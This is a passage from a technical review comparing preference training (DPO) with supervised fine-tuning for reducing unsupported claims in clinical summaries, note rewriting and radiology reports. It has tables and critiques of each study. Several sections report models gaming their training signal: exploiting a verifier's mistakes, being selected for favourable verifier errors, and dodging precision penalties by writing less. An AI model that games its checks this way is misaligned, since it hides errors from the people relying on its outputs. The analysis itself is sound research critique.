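These numbers are too small to establish the explanation, and the categories are not clearly separated. In one example from the labelling guide, a summary reports no blood clots although an ultrasound had found one, and the guide classifies this as an unsupported condition. Instructions that reverse a finding or change a dose could harm patients, so if the pattern is real, a hospital might need to keep a checking step even after preference training.

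### How much the counts can show

If errors occurred independently, a gap as large as the one between 29 and 15 would arise by chance about 5% of the time. But errors cluster in certain summaries, which makes the result less certain. Llama 2 trained on the original instructions averaged 2.60 errors per summary with a standard deviation of 2.39, a wider spread than independent errors would produce. The gap between 29 and 22 for the prompted detector could easily be due to chance. The rise from 29 to 57 after SFT is the best supported of the three differences, and it agrees with the earlier experiment on cleaned references.

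The researchers also chose results in a way that favours their methods. The experiment used both detectors, but for DPO the paper gives only the result with MedCAT, which it labels "best". If the researchers compared several versions on the same test summaries, the best one probably benefited from some luck. The paper doesn't report the number of preference pairs either, so it is hard to judge how much data the method needs.

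The 74% reduction from 57 errors to 15 is not a fair comparison of DPO with SFT, because the two methods learned from different texts. SFT used the doctors' instructions, including their unsupported details, while DPO used the model's own drafts and revisions. Supervised training on the revised summaries would have separated the effect of the loss from the effect of the data. The researchers also did not report DPO on revisions made without a detector. Those revisions contained about as many errors as the drafts, so they might have been poor training data, but only training on them could show how much the detector contributed to the trained model.

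## Hospital-course summaries checked claim by claim

VERI-DPO, a method from 2026, also relies on automatic error detection, but its developers tested how much the detection contributed. They had Llama 3.1 8B write several summaries of each set of hospital records, checked every claim with an automatic verifier, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the better-supported summaries. This sharply reduced the share of claims that conflicted with the records. Training on randomly labelled pairs changed little, so the verifier's labels mattered, even though most of its strict error flags were wrong. The gain was much smaller in a test on 1,000 patients from a later period.

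The experiments on discharge instructions used the hospital course as the source, but here the hospital course is the summary, and its source is the notes that staff wrote during the stay.

### The VeriFact-BHC dataset

The records and the main test come from VeriFact-BHC, a dataset that Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *VeriFact*. They took 100 patients from MIMIC-III and collected two hospital courses for each, one from the clinician's discharge summary and one that Llama 3.1 70B had written from the other notes. They split both texts into statements, and three clinicians looked for evidence of each statement in the patient's notes. The current release, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues' *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), has 13,070 statements with three possible labels:

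- **Supported:** the notes fully support the statement.
- **Not Supported:** the notes contradict the statement, support only part of it or otherwise fail to bear it out.
- **Not Addressed:** the notes don't mention the matter.

One model-written summary describes a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. It states that doctors intubated him because of worsening septic shock, but according to the notes they did so for a procedure, so the claim is Not Supported. The summary also mentions vomiting, which the notes don't, so that claim is Not Addressed. The two labels roughly match intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, but the boundary between them is unreliable. Chung and colleagues' automatic checker labelled a history of cardiomyopathy in the same summary as Not Supported, although its stated reason was that the notes never mentioned one.

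VERI-DPO's main measure is the share of claims labelled Not Supported. A completely invented follow-up appointment would not raise that share, because it would be labelled Not Addressed.

The clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling claims, about two and a half minutes per label. They agreed 88.5% of the time on short claims from the model-written summaries, but Chung and colleagues found that agreement fell to 34.0% for claims that at least one clinician marked as Not Supported. If this figure is an average over pairs of clinicians, a two-to-one split counts as 33%, so the clinicians would seldom have been unanimous that a claim was wrong. Some of an automatic verifier's apparent mistakes may therefore be claims that experts would also disagree about.

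### How VERI-DPO makes a pair

Each prompt contains a selection of evidence from one patient's notes. The model writes eight summaries, a program splits them into claims, and the verifier searches the patient's records for evidence about each claim. Let $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_C$ be the numbers of claims that it labels Supported, Not Supported and Not Addressed. The utility of a summary has the form

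$$U(y) = \lambda_A n_A - \lambda_B n_B - \lambda_C n_C + \text{coverage} - \text{repetition} - \text{meta-text},$$

where the $\lambda$ weights set the importance of each label. The last three terms reward checkable content and penalise repeated text and remarks about the task itself, such as "Here is the summary".

Two summaries of the same evidence form a pair if they meet these conditions:

- Their utilities differ by at least 2.0, and the one with the higher utility becomes the preferred summary.
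- The preferred summary stays below a cap on claims flagged as errors, and the rejected one contains errors that the verifier flagged under a stricter standard.
- The two summaries contain similar numbers of claims.

The training is ordinary DPO. The pairs are on-policy because all the texts come from the model being trained. Once trained, the model writes one summary without the verifier.

### Why the claim counts have to match

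Suppose a patient's notes describe pneumonia, an irregular heartbeat and an echocardiogram that showed mildly reduced heart function. Here are two invented summaries.

> **E.** She had pneumonia and received ceftriaxone. She developed atrial fibrillation, which metoprolol controlled. Her echocardiogram was normal. She went home on apixaban.

> **F.** She had pneumonia and received ceftriaxone.

E makes six claims, and the notes support all but the one about the echocardiogram. F makes two, both supported. A third summary, G, is the same as E except that it reports the echocardiogram correctly. The scores in the table use a weight of 1 for each supported claim and 1.10 for each unsupported one, and omit the terms for coverage, repetition and meta-text.

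| Summary | Supported | Not Supported | Score per claim | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (one error) | 5 | 1 | 0.65 | 3.9 |
| F (short) | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| G (corrected) | 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 6.0 |

Ranking the summaries by score per claim would put F ahead of E, and training on that pair would teach the model to leave out the heart problem and the blood thinner. Ranking by total score puts E ahead of F, which would reward a summary that contains an error. Requiring both summaries in a pair to have the same number of claims excludes this pair under either ranking. G and E have the same number of claims and differ by 2.1 points, so they can form a pair, and training on it can teach the model only the correct echocardiogram result.

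Training for precision alone often makes models say less. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models in its experiments commonly avoided errors by giving brief or uninformative answers. To prevent this, the researchers added a bonus whenever an LLM judge preferred the new answer to the original model's for its information content. This barely increased the number of claims, probably because the original answers contained so many hallucinations that the judge kept choosing the shorter new ones. The researchers also rewarded answers for making as many claims as the original model's, and found a trade-off between the number of claims and accuracy.

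In their DPO experiment on factual questions, Chen and colleagues used a safeguard similar to VERI-DPO's. They paired two answers only if their lengths differed by no more than about 10% and their precision differed by more than 10 percentage points. Without the limit on length, the more accurate answer would usually be the shorter one, and DPO could train the model to shorten answers instead of correcting them.

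Counting claims measures content better than counting words does, but it gives every claim equal weight. A summary could replace "She went home on apixaban" with "She was in hospital" and keep the same count. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that claim checking cannot detect omissions, since it only examines what a summary contains. To detect them, VERI-DPO would need a list of facts that each summary should include.

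### Useful pairs from an unreliable verifier

Only about 29% of the verifier's strict error flags were correct, so a program that deleted every flagged claim would remove more than two valid claims for each real error. The flags can still help compare whole summaries, as long as flagged claims are wrong more often than unflagged ones.

Suppose that 29% of flagged claims and 5% of unflagged claims are wrong, and that the errors are independent. A 20-claim summary contains one error on average if it has no flags, 1.24 if it has one, and 2.2 if it has five. The next table shows how often the unflagged summary would be the more accurate one.

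| Flags in the rejected summary | Preferred summary has fewer errors | Same number | Preferred summary has more errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| 5 | 67% | 19% | 14% |

A difference of one flag is a poor basis for labelling one summary as better than another, but a difference of five gives the right order almost five times as often as the wrong one. VERI-DPO's pairs are much closer to a five-flag difference. In the pairs used for its component tests, the preferred summaries averaged 0.5 claims labelled Not Supported and the rejected ones 4.8. These counts include both strict and ordinary flags, which may differ in precision. Gao and colleagues also found, on Reddit summaries, that DPO tolerates a moderate share of random labelling errors.

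The assumption of independence is too optimistic. If the verifier's search misses the note about an operation, it may flag every claim about that operation, so one mistake can produce five flags. Systematic errors are worse, because collecting more pairs would not correct them. For example, a verifier that regularly fails to find evidence for drug doses would teach the model to leave out doses.

### Results for 20 patients

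The main test used 120 prompts from 20 patients who were not in the training data. GPT-4o, which was not used to make the pairs or choose the model, also judged the claims. The table shows the share of claims that each judge labelled Not Supported and the average number that GPT-4o judged to be supported.

| Method | Not Supported: training verifier (%) | Not Supported: GPT-4o (%) | Supported claims: GPT-4o | Length (characters) |
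|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.7 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 1,855 |
| SFT on the preferred summaries | 10.1 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 1,865 |
| Best of eight | 3.4 | 8.3 | 14.4 | 1,900 |
| VERI-DPO | 1.9 | 6.4 | 14.6 | 2,159 |

The training verifier measured a fall of 82%, while GPT-4o measured 45%. GPT-4o's figure is the better estimate, since a model trained on a verifier's labels also learns to exploit the verifier's mistakes. By GPT-4o's count, unsupported claims fell from 2.1 to 1.3 per summary on average. The trained model's summaries were 16% longer and contained more supported claims, so the improvement did not come from writing less.

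Each judge found lower error rates after training in the summaries for 18 of the 20 patients. Averaged by patient, the error rate measured by GPT-4o fell by 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 8.0). The improvement is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, although a sample of only 20 intensive-care patients can't represent the full range of hospital cases.

These rates leave out the Not Addressed claims. Judging by the counts, GPT-4o put roughly a fifth of all claims in that category both before and after training, more than it labelled Not Supported. Some may be mislabelled, because GPT-4o saw only the evidence in the prompt, whereas the training verifier could search all the patient's notes.

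SFT used the same preferred summaries as DPO but hardly improved the model. Although those summaries contained few flagged claims, the SFT model's own summaries had almost as many flagged claims as before training. This is probably because the facts in a good summary of one patient's stay don't help the model summarise another's. DPO also uses the rejected summary, which gives an example of what can go wrong, such as reporting a normal result when the notes describe an abnormal one.

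*Best-of-eight selection* uses the verifier without any training. The untrained model writes eight summaries, and a program keeps the one with the highest value of

$$R(y) = n_A - 1.10\,n_B.$$

Choosing the best of eight summaries lowered the rate measured by GPT-4o by 3.3 points, compared with 5.2 for VERI-DPO, and requires eight rounds of writing and checking for every new summary. The improvement measured by GPT-4o was less than half of what the training verifier had measured for best-of-eight, and about 60% for VERI-DPO. Best-of-eight partly selects for summaries on which the verifier happened to make favourable mistakes. In VERI-DPO, such chance mistakes should partly cancel out over many training pairs.

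### The blinded review

Two researchers who specialise in generating clinical text and summarising medical reports compared 50 pairs of summaries, one from each model. They saw the same evidence as the models but not which model wrote each summary. The table shows the totals from their 100 judgements.

| Question | VERI-DPO better | Untrained better | Tie or other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual faithfulness | 56 | 18 | 26 |
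| Keeping important information | 47 | 20 | 33 |
| Overall preference | 51 | 19 | 30 |

All three differences were statistically significant when the developers averaged the judgements by patient. The second row is particularly useful because it addresses the weakness of counting claims. At least by these reviewers' standards, the trained model did not maintain its claim count by including trivial claims.

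The two reviewers gave the same answer in only 58% to 64% of cases, depending on the question, but each favoured VERI-DPO on all three questions. Neither was a practising clinician. They could compare a summary with the evidence, but a doctor would be better placed to notice that a missing drug or an incorrect sequence of events could affect treatment. The review also recorded preferences rather than errors, so it doesn't show how many mistakes remained or how serious they were.

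### Random pairs and missing coverage controls

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the developers built four sets of pairs from the same 1,513 prompts and trained three models on each. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Training pairs | Not Supported: training verifier (%) | Not Supported: GPT-4o (%) | Supported claims: GPT-4o | Duplication score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
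| All rules | 1.3 | 7.4 | 13.1 | 0.018 |
| Random pairs and labels | 10.3 | 10.2 | 11.6 | 0.084 |
| No caps or strict-flag requirement | 2.0 | 7.1 | 13.9 | 0.008 |
| No coverage controls | 1.6 | 8.6 | 12.4 | 0.090 |

Training on random pairs left the error rate close to that of the untrained model, so DPO on the model's own summaries does not by itself make them more accurate. Most of the improvement comes from the verifier's flags, even though they are unreliable.

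The models trained with all the rules averaged 7.4% under GPT-4o, compared with 6.4% for the model in the main test. The figures may differ because the developers chose the main-test model using a separate group of patients, and because the component tests used a reconstruction of that model's training set. Someone repeating the method would probably get a result closer to 7.4%.

As expected, removing the coverage controls left the preferred summaries with fewer claims than the rejected ones. The difference was 1.6 claims, compared with close to zero under all the rules. The gap in flagged claims widened from 4.3 to 4.8, so the pairs looked better by the verifier's count alone. In summaries from the model trained on these pairs, GPT-4o found more errors and fewer supported claims than with the controls, but the training verifier's results barely differed, so a developer relying on that verifier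 alone would have missed the decline.

Still, these models made more supported claims than the models trained on random pairs, so they did not simply learn to say less. Their duplication score was about the same, which suggests that the controls reduced existing repetition rather than preventing new repetition. The controls are worth having because leaving them out reduced the gain in this experiment, though it did not cause a collapse into short summaries.

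The rules about caps and strict flags seem unnecessary. Without them, GPT-4o found more supported claims, and its rate of unsupported claims did not differ significantly.

### The test on 1,000 later patients

The developers then tested the main model, without further training, on 1,000 patients from *MIMIC-IV-Ext-BHC*, which Aali, Van Veen and colleagues (2025) built from discharge notes from 2008 to 2019. They fixed the patients, prompts and analysis before seeing any results. They kept only admissions that appeared to be from after 2012, when MIMIC-III's coverage ends. Both judges labelled the same 20,071 claims.

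| Share of claims (%) | Verifier: before | Verifier: after | GPT-4o: before | GPT-4o: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 93.6 | 98.2 | 81.7 | 85.0 |
| Not Supported | 1.9 | 0.9 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| Not Addressed | 4.4 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

The rate of unsupported claims halved as measured by the verifier, but fell by less than a tenth as measured by GPT-4o. Both drops were about one percentage point, which at ten claims per summary means one fewer unsupported claim in every ten summaries. Omission doesn't explain the change, because the number of claims stayed the same and the summaries became only 4% shorter.

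The gap between the judges has two possible explanations. Most of GPT-4o's extra flags could be false alarms, in which case training removed a large share of a small number of real errors. Or the verifier could miss most real errors, in which case training removed only the kinds it can detect. The automatic labels are compatible with both explanations, so clinicians would have to check a sample of the claims to decide between them.

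The source texts may also have made the task easier. Aali and colleagues explain that the input in this dataset is the patient's discharge note with the hospital course removed. A doctor has already organised the history, treatments and instructions in that note, whereas the MIMIC-III sources are separate intensive care notes and reports on scans and heart tests. An easier task would fit the verifier's low starting rate of 1.9%, but not GPT-4o's, which was almost the same as in the main test.

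Claims that the notes don't address fell by a third according to GPT-4o, more than unsupported claims did. Kuthpadi Seethakantha and colleagues saw a similar pattern in discharge instructions, where DPO removed most additions but no contradictions. In the main VERI-DPO test, however, the rate of unsupported claims nearly halved. GPT-4o found at least one claim of either kind in 75.9% of the later patients' summaries before training and in 67.6% afterwards. If its labels are roughly right, most of the summaries would still need correcting.

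Testing on later patients is more demanding than testing on another sample from the same years, but these patients were treated at the same Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess. Another hospital may use different abbreviations, templates and record systems, which could affect both the verifier and the summariser.

Methods of this kind have not always held up when other researchers repeated them. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced five ways of training models to answer questions more accurately, using the same Llama 3.1 8B model that VERI-DPO starts from. On a common set of tests, they found no significant overall gain over the original model. They reproduced FLAME's improvement in biographies, but not its claim that helpfulness was preserved. They traced much of the problem to rewards that favoured a certain format, length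 or brevity. They ran the method of Chen and colleagues for only a tenth of the original training steps, so that result is weak evidence about the full method.

VERI-DPO has two advantages over those five methods. Its model has the evidence in the prompt, and its preference pairs don't reward shorter answers. But all of its results, including the test on later patients, come from its own developers.

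## Preference training and supervised training across clinical tasks

In the VERI-DPO experiment, supervised training on good hospital summaries hardly reduced errors, while DPO on the same summaries clearly reduced them. Results on other clinical tasks were less consistent. DPO improved short summaries and the sorting of patients' messages, but supervised training was enough for a simple classification task and about as good as DPO for answering questions about medical images. Some of the apparent gains in accuracy may be changes in style, because different systems wrote the preferred and rejected texts.

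### Four tasks with the same two models

In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on four tasks. They first trained each model with SFT, then trained the best SFT version with DPO, using the same preferred texts and adding a rejected text for each.

| Task | Training examples | Preferred text | Rejected text |
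|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a patient has a urinary tract infection | 300 | Correct category | Other category |
| Answer open-ended medical exam questions | 4,095 | Official answer | Random wrong option from the original question |
| Summarise a discharge note in two or three sentences | 4,500 | GPT-4's summary | Llama 2 7B's summary |
| Sort patients' messages by urgency and by who should reply | 1,300 | A physician's decision | The opposite decision |

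The next table shows $F_1$ scores for classification and sorting, and GPT-4's ratings of the summaries on a scale from 1 to 5. An $F_1$ score is 1 when the model finds every case and raises no false alarms.

| Task | Llama 3: untrained | Llama 3: SFT | Llama 3: SFT, then DPO | Mistral: untrained | Mistral: SFT | Mistral: SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection or not ($F_1$) | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
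| Exam questions (% correct) | 7 | 28 | 36 | 22 | 33 | 40 |
| Summaries (1–5) | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |
| Who should reply ($F_1$) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Urgency ($F_1$) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

DPO raised the ratings of the summaries slightly more than SFT did. Because they tested several tasks, Savage and colleagues counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.01. The gains from DPO were significant for both models (p < 0.001), while the gain from SFT was significant for Llama 3 (p = 0.005) but not for Mistral (p = 0.04).

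These ratings are weak evidence that the summaries became more accurate. GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries and also graded the results, so a model could raise its score by writing more like GPT-4. The rejected summaries all came from Llama 2, so DPO had a consistent difference in style to learn from. The ratings also covered general quality and did not count unsupported statements separately, and no clinician graded the summaries.

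SFT alone was enough to classify infections. Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, while DPO gives models a deeper comprehension of complex tasks by contrasting good and bad answers. A simpler explanation is that SFT had already brought both models close to a perfect score on infection classification, so DPO had almost nothing left to improve.

The results for patients' messages are also hard to reconcile with the idea that models learn comprehension from the rejected answers. When only two answers are possible, the correct one implies the wrong one, so the rejected answer adds no information. DPO still raised Llama 3's score for choosing who should reply from 0.58 to 0.74. This gain must come from how the two methods adjust the model or from the additional training, and the experiment does not separate these. One physician labelled all the messages,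 so the models may partly have learned that physician's habits.

The exam questions are better evidence that rejected answers are useful, because a plausible wrong diagnosis contains information that the right one lacks. Two physicians graded the answers and agreed on 97.2% of them, so the gain on these questions is the most reliable of those from DPO. DPO took two to four times as much computing time as SFT. For summaries, 1,000 training steps took about 50 minutes with SFT and 160 with DPO.

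### Rewriting nursing notes

Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise*, report much larger gains from DPO, but for rewriting notes rather than summarising them. They trained Mistral 7B to rewrite intensive-care nurses' notes about patients with heart failure, prompting it for a clear, professional version with fewer abbreviations and the same clinical content.

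The 21,210 preference pairs came from three versions of each of 7,070 notes: the nurse's original, a rewrite by Mistral and a rewrite by GPT. GPT's version was preferred to both of the others, which accounts for two pairs per note. The total is three per note, so the third pair probably ranked Mistral's version above the original.

Pairs that reject the original note in favour of a rewrite cannot teach a model to be more faithful, because the original is the source and a rewrite can at best be equally accurate. Training on them rewards full sentences, headings and expanded abbreviations, and discourages copying. It also rewards any invented details in the preferred rewrite. Fan and colleagues describe GPT's rewrites as expert-verified, but elsewhere state that no human experts validated the pairs.

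Style probably explains much of the improvement in the automatic scores. BLEU, which measures how much of a text's wording also occurs in a reference and penalises texts that are too short, rose 84%, from 0.173 to 0.318. ROUGE-1, which Fan and colleagues calculated as recall, rose only from 0.735 to 0.762, probably because the untrained model already included most of the reference's wording but surrounded it with extra text that training removed. Some of the extra text was invented, such as an MRI scan that the note never mentioned. But BLEU also penalises harmless extra text, and the references were GPT's rewrites, whose style the model had just learned.

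Clinical experts also rated 100 notes from each system from 0 to 100, and these ratings are better evidence. Accuracy rose from 65.2 to 79.6 and completeness from 62.8 to 77.3. The rating for structure rose by only six points, which was not statistically significant, so better layout is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Still, Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers noticed fewer errors in assertive text, and a more professional tone could have had a similar effect here. Fan and colleagues do not describe blinding the experts.

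An example from the paper shows why the errors need to be counted separately. A nurse's note recorded changes to three ventilator settings, including reductions in the oxygen level to 50% and in the pressure at the end of each breath to 7.5. The trained model wrote that the oxygen level had come down "from 60% to 50%", although the note gave no starting value. It also invented starting values for two other settings and assigned the 7.5 to the wrong kind of pressure. The untrained model mislabelled two settings in the same note but did not invent any starting values.

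The experiment is weak evidence on whether DPO is better than SFT. The SFT model was trained on only 500 examples, and Fan and colleagues report only its perplexity. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and a predictable text can still contain errors such as a wrong dose.

### An early experiment with physicians' choices

In *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-Clinic, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using notes from a stronger model and preferences from physicians. LLaMA-Clinic writes two sections of a clinical note from a conversation between a doctor and a patient: the patient's own account, and the doctor's assessment and plan.

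The preference training had two stages. In each round of the first stage, the current model wrote the rejected note and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the preferred one. Wang and colleagues call this on-policy training, although only the rejected notes came from the model being trained. In the second stage, the model wrote three notes for each of 147 conversations. Physicians picked the best and worst notes and made small corrections to the best.

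The table shows ROUGE-1 scores up to the end of the first stage. Gemini's notes served as the references.

| Stage | Patient's account | Assessment and plan |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| More pretraining, on hospital courses | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| SFT | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Three rounds of DPO with Gemini's notes | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The extra pretraining damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, and SFT only partly repaired it. When Wang and colleagues skipped the extra pretraining, SFT lowered both scores. DPO then produced the highest scores. However, SFT and DPO used different halves of the training data, and the scores measure similarity to the output of Gemini, which also wrote DPO's preferred texts. In the published example, the SFT model's note was too wordy and DPO brought it into Gemini's format, which would raise the ROUGE score whether or not the facts improved.

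Three other physicians then rated notes for 40 further conversations without knowing who had written them. They rated LLaMA-Clinic's notes "acceptable" or better in 90.4% of evaluations. These notes scored slightly lower than physicians' own for accuracy but slightly higher for readiness for use. Wang and colleagues suggest that doctors may tolerate minor factual errors in a note that needs less editing. If so, a model trained on physicians' preferences for the more "ready" note could learn to include such errors.

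The physicians did not rate notes the model wrote before preference training, so the study cannot show how much that training improved accuracy. However, two of the three physicians who supplied the preferences noticed fewer hallucinations after the first round of their feedback.

### Reports on medical images

A radiology report describes an image, so writing one is not summarisation in the usual sense. A program has no source text to check each claim against, and most experiments use the radiologist's report as the standard instead. That report may contain statements the image doesn't support.

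References to earlier scans are a common example. Radiologists often compare two images and write that a finding is unchanged. A model trained on their reports may write the same thing after seeing only one image. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to remove such references from 19,806 chest X-ray reports, with the edited reports serving as the preferred texts and the originals as the rejected ones.

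They also tried giving less weight to the lines that GPT-4 had not changed. In the table, RadCliQ is an automatic score for clinical accuracy, where lower is better. The last column comes from an expert review of 33 cases.

| Training | Lines per report that mention an earlier scan | RadCliQ | Reports with a major error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 1.39 | 64 |
| SFT on edited reports | 1.28 | 1.01 | 61 |
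| DPO | 0.42 | 1.34 | 64 |
| DPO, unedited lines at half weight | 0.28 | 1.42 | 85 |
| DPO, unedited lines ignored | 0.39 | 1.36 | 70 |

DPO removed most of the invented references to earlier scans but did not reduce major errors. SFT had the best accuracy score but produced almost as many invented references as before. The results don't establish Banerjee and colleagues' conclusion that the DPO loss is necessary to suppress these references, because GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of them from the training reports. By the researchers' keyword count, the edited reports still averaged 1.17 lines that mentioned an earlier scan, close to the SFT model's 1.28. Cleaner reports might have allowed SFT to work too. DPO could do better than its preferred texts because it learned from the difference between them and the originals, which averaged 2.95 such lines.

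DPO has less of an advantage in broader tests. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared nine variants of DPO on two models that read medical images. All nine improved the accuracy of answers to questions about images by 0.3 to 4.1 percentage points, but SFT improved it by 2.3 and 2.8 points. For written reports, no variant was consistently better than the others.

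Experts examined 40 image captions from one of the models, LLaVA-Med, and found severe misreadings of the image in 82.5% before training, 85% after SFT and 50% after DPO with errors planted by GPT-4o. Minor misreadings rose from 7.5% to 30% with DPO, so part of the improvement was a shift from severe to minor mistakes. Kim and colleagues then built preference pairs around four common errors, such as confusing left with right. Training on these pairs brought accuracy on the questions to 45.5%, compared with 42.0% for the best of the nine variants and 41.0% for SFT. They did not report results for SFT on the new examples, so part of this gain may come from the choice of examples.

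The rejected report also has to be similar enough to the correct one. In *RRG-DPO*, Liu, Wei and colleagues first used a random patient's report as the rejected text, and every measure of quality fell. When they instead chose a closely related report that disagreed about the abnormalities, the $F_1$ score for detecting abnormalities rose from 0.380 to 0.420. Changes to the loss raised it further to 0.443. One change protected the sentences in the rejected report that were also true of the patient.

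*Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, June 2026) examined which words DPO makes more likely. The word "left" or "right" may determine which of two otherwise identical reports is correct, but DPO compares only the reports' overall probabilities. The researchers trained three models from the same starting point, each with a different method, and measured how much each model's training raised the probability of the medical words in correct reports. The DPO model showed the largest increase in only 14% of reports, while the model trained with their own method, FIRE-MPO, did so in 59%.

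If the three models performed equally, each would get about a third. The 14% therefore shows that DPO favours medical words less than the other two models do, not that only 14% of its effect falls on those words.

FIRE-MPO changes both the preference pairs and the loss. A program edits only the clinical errors in the model's own answer, so both texts in a pair have the same style. The loss counts only the phrases that differ, much as Mask-DPO's loss counts only part of each text. The next table shows the effect of each change separately, measured by accuracy on a set of questions about medical images.

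| Pairs | DPO loss (%) | FIRE-MPO loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both texts in the style of the reference answers | 62.0 | 63.8 |
| The model's own answer with clinical edits | 64.3 | 68.1 |

Better preference pairs helped even with ordinary DPO. When the researchers instead used reference answers as the preferred texts and the model's own answers as the rejected ones, the model learned to match the references' length but did not become more accurate. The pairs used by Savage and colleagues and the first-stage pairs used by Wang and colleagues have a similar weakness, because the preferred and rejected texts came from different models.

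Focusing on a few words also has a risk, so FIRE-MPO includes a penalty that keeps the model's predictions for the other words close to the starting model's. Without this penalty, the score for clinical correctness of X-ray reports fell from 80.7 to 58.4.

### Errors, labels and omissions

The tasks differ in ways that affect what preference training can achieve.

| Task | A typical error | Who can label it | What an omission can cost |
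|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a case | The wrong category | Anyone with a clear written rule | Nothing, since the answer is one label |
| Sorting messages | An urgent message marked as routine | A clinician who knows the clinic's criteria | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Rewriting a nursing note | A changed or invented measurement | A careful reader with the original note | A lost dose or reading |
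| Summarising a hospital stay | An unsupported diagnosis | A clinician with the full record | A missed drug, warning or follow-up |
| Describing an X-ray | A finding that isn't there | A radiologist with the image | An untreated disease |

For the first two tasks, the correct label is all the model should produce, and counting wrong labels captures every failure. SFT is therefore a natural first choice, although the sorting results show that DPO can still help. The other tasks have many acceptable outputs. A reference shows only one of them, while a well-made preference pair can isolate a specific mistake.

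Omissions are much harder to label than additions. A reader can catch an invented value by checking it against the nursing note, but recognising a harmful omission in SYNFAC-EDIT's discharge instructions required clinical knowledge, and VERI-DPO's claim checks could not detect omissions.

Radiology has a partial solution, because a program can label both the generated report and the radiologist's from a list of 14 labels, then count missed abnormalities separately from false ones. With *RRG-DPO*, one model found 48.7% of abnormalities, up from 36.7%, while the share of its reported abnormalities that were correct barely changed. A similar checklist for hospital summaries would need many more entries, and their importance would vary from patient to patient.

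### What models achieved without preference training

A hospital can also adapt a model by putting examples in its prompt. In *Clinical Text Summarization*, Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) compared this method with QLoRA, a memory-efficient form of supervised fine-tuning, on eight models. Even one example helped in almost every case. The best system was GPT-4 with as many examples as its prompt could hold.

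Ten physicians compared GPT-4's summaries of radiology reports, patients' questions and progress notes with summaries by medical experts. They preferred GPT-4's in 36% of comparisons, preferred the experts' in 19% and rated the two about equally in 45%. GPT-4's summaries also contained significantly fewer errors overall. Automatic metrics correlated with the physicians' ratings at only about 0.2, which is another reason to give little weight to the BLEU gains for nursing notes.

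Prompting a stronger model worked well in the LLaMA-Clinic study too. Gemini received the highest average scores for accuracy, completeness and readiness, ahead of both LLaMA-Clinic and the physicians. The main reasons to train a small model are therefore that a hospital can keep patients' data on its own computers and pay less. Wang and colleagues estimated that a million notes would cost $800 with LLaMA-Clinic and $3,000 with Gemini, at 2024 prices and excluding training.

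*Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (2025), a review of the field, disputes Van Veen and colleagues' claim that language models can outperform medical experts, and questions their study's design and evaluation. The review argues that a good summary has to suit a particular reader and purpose, which Van Veen and colleagues acknowledge they did not take into account.

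According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, Bednarczyk and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of medical summarisation and found that only two tested whether their results held on independent data from other institutions or populations. Only one analysed how the model's errors could harm patients.
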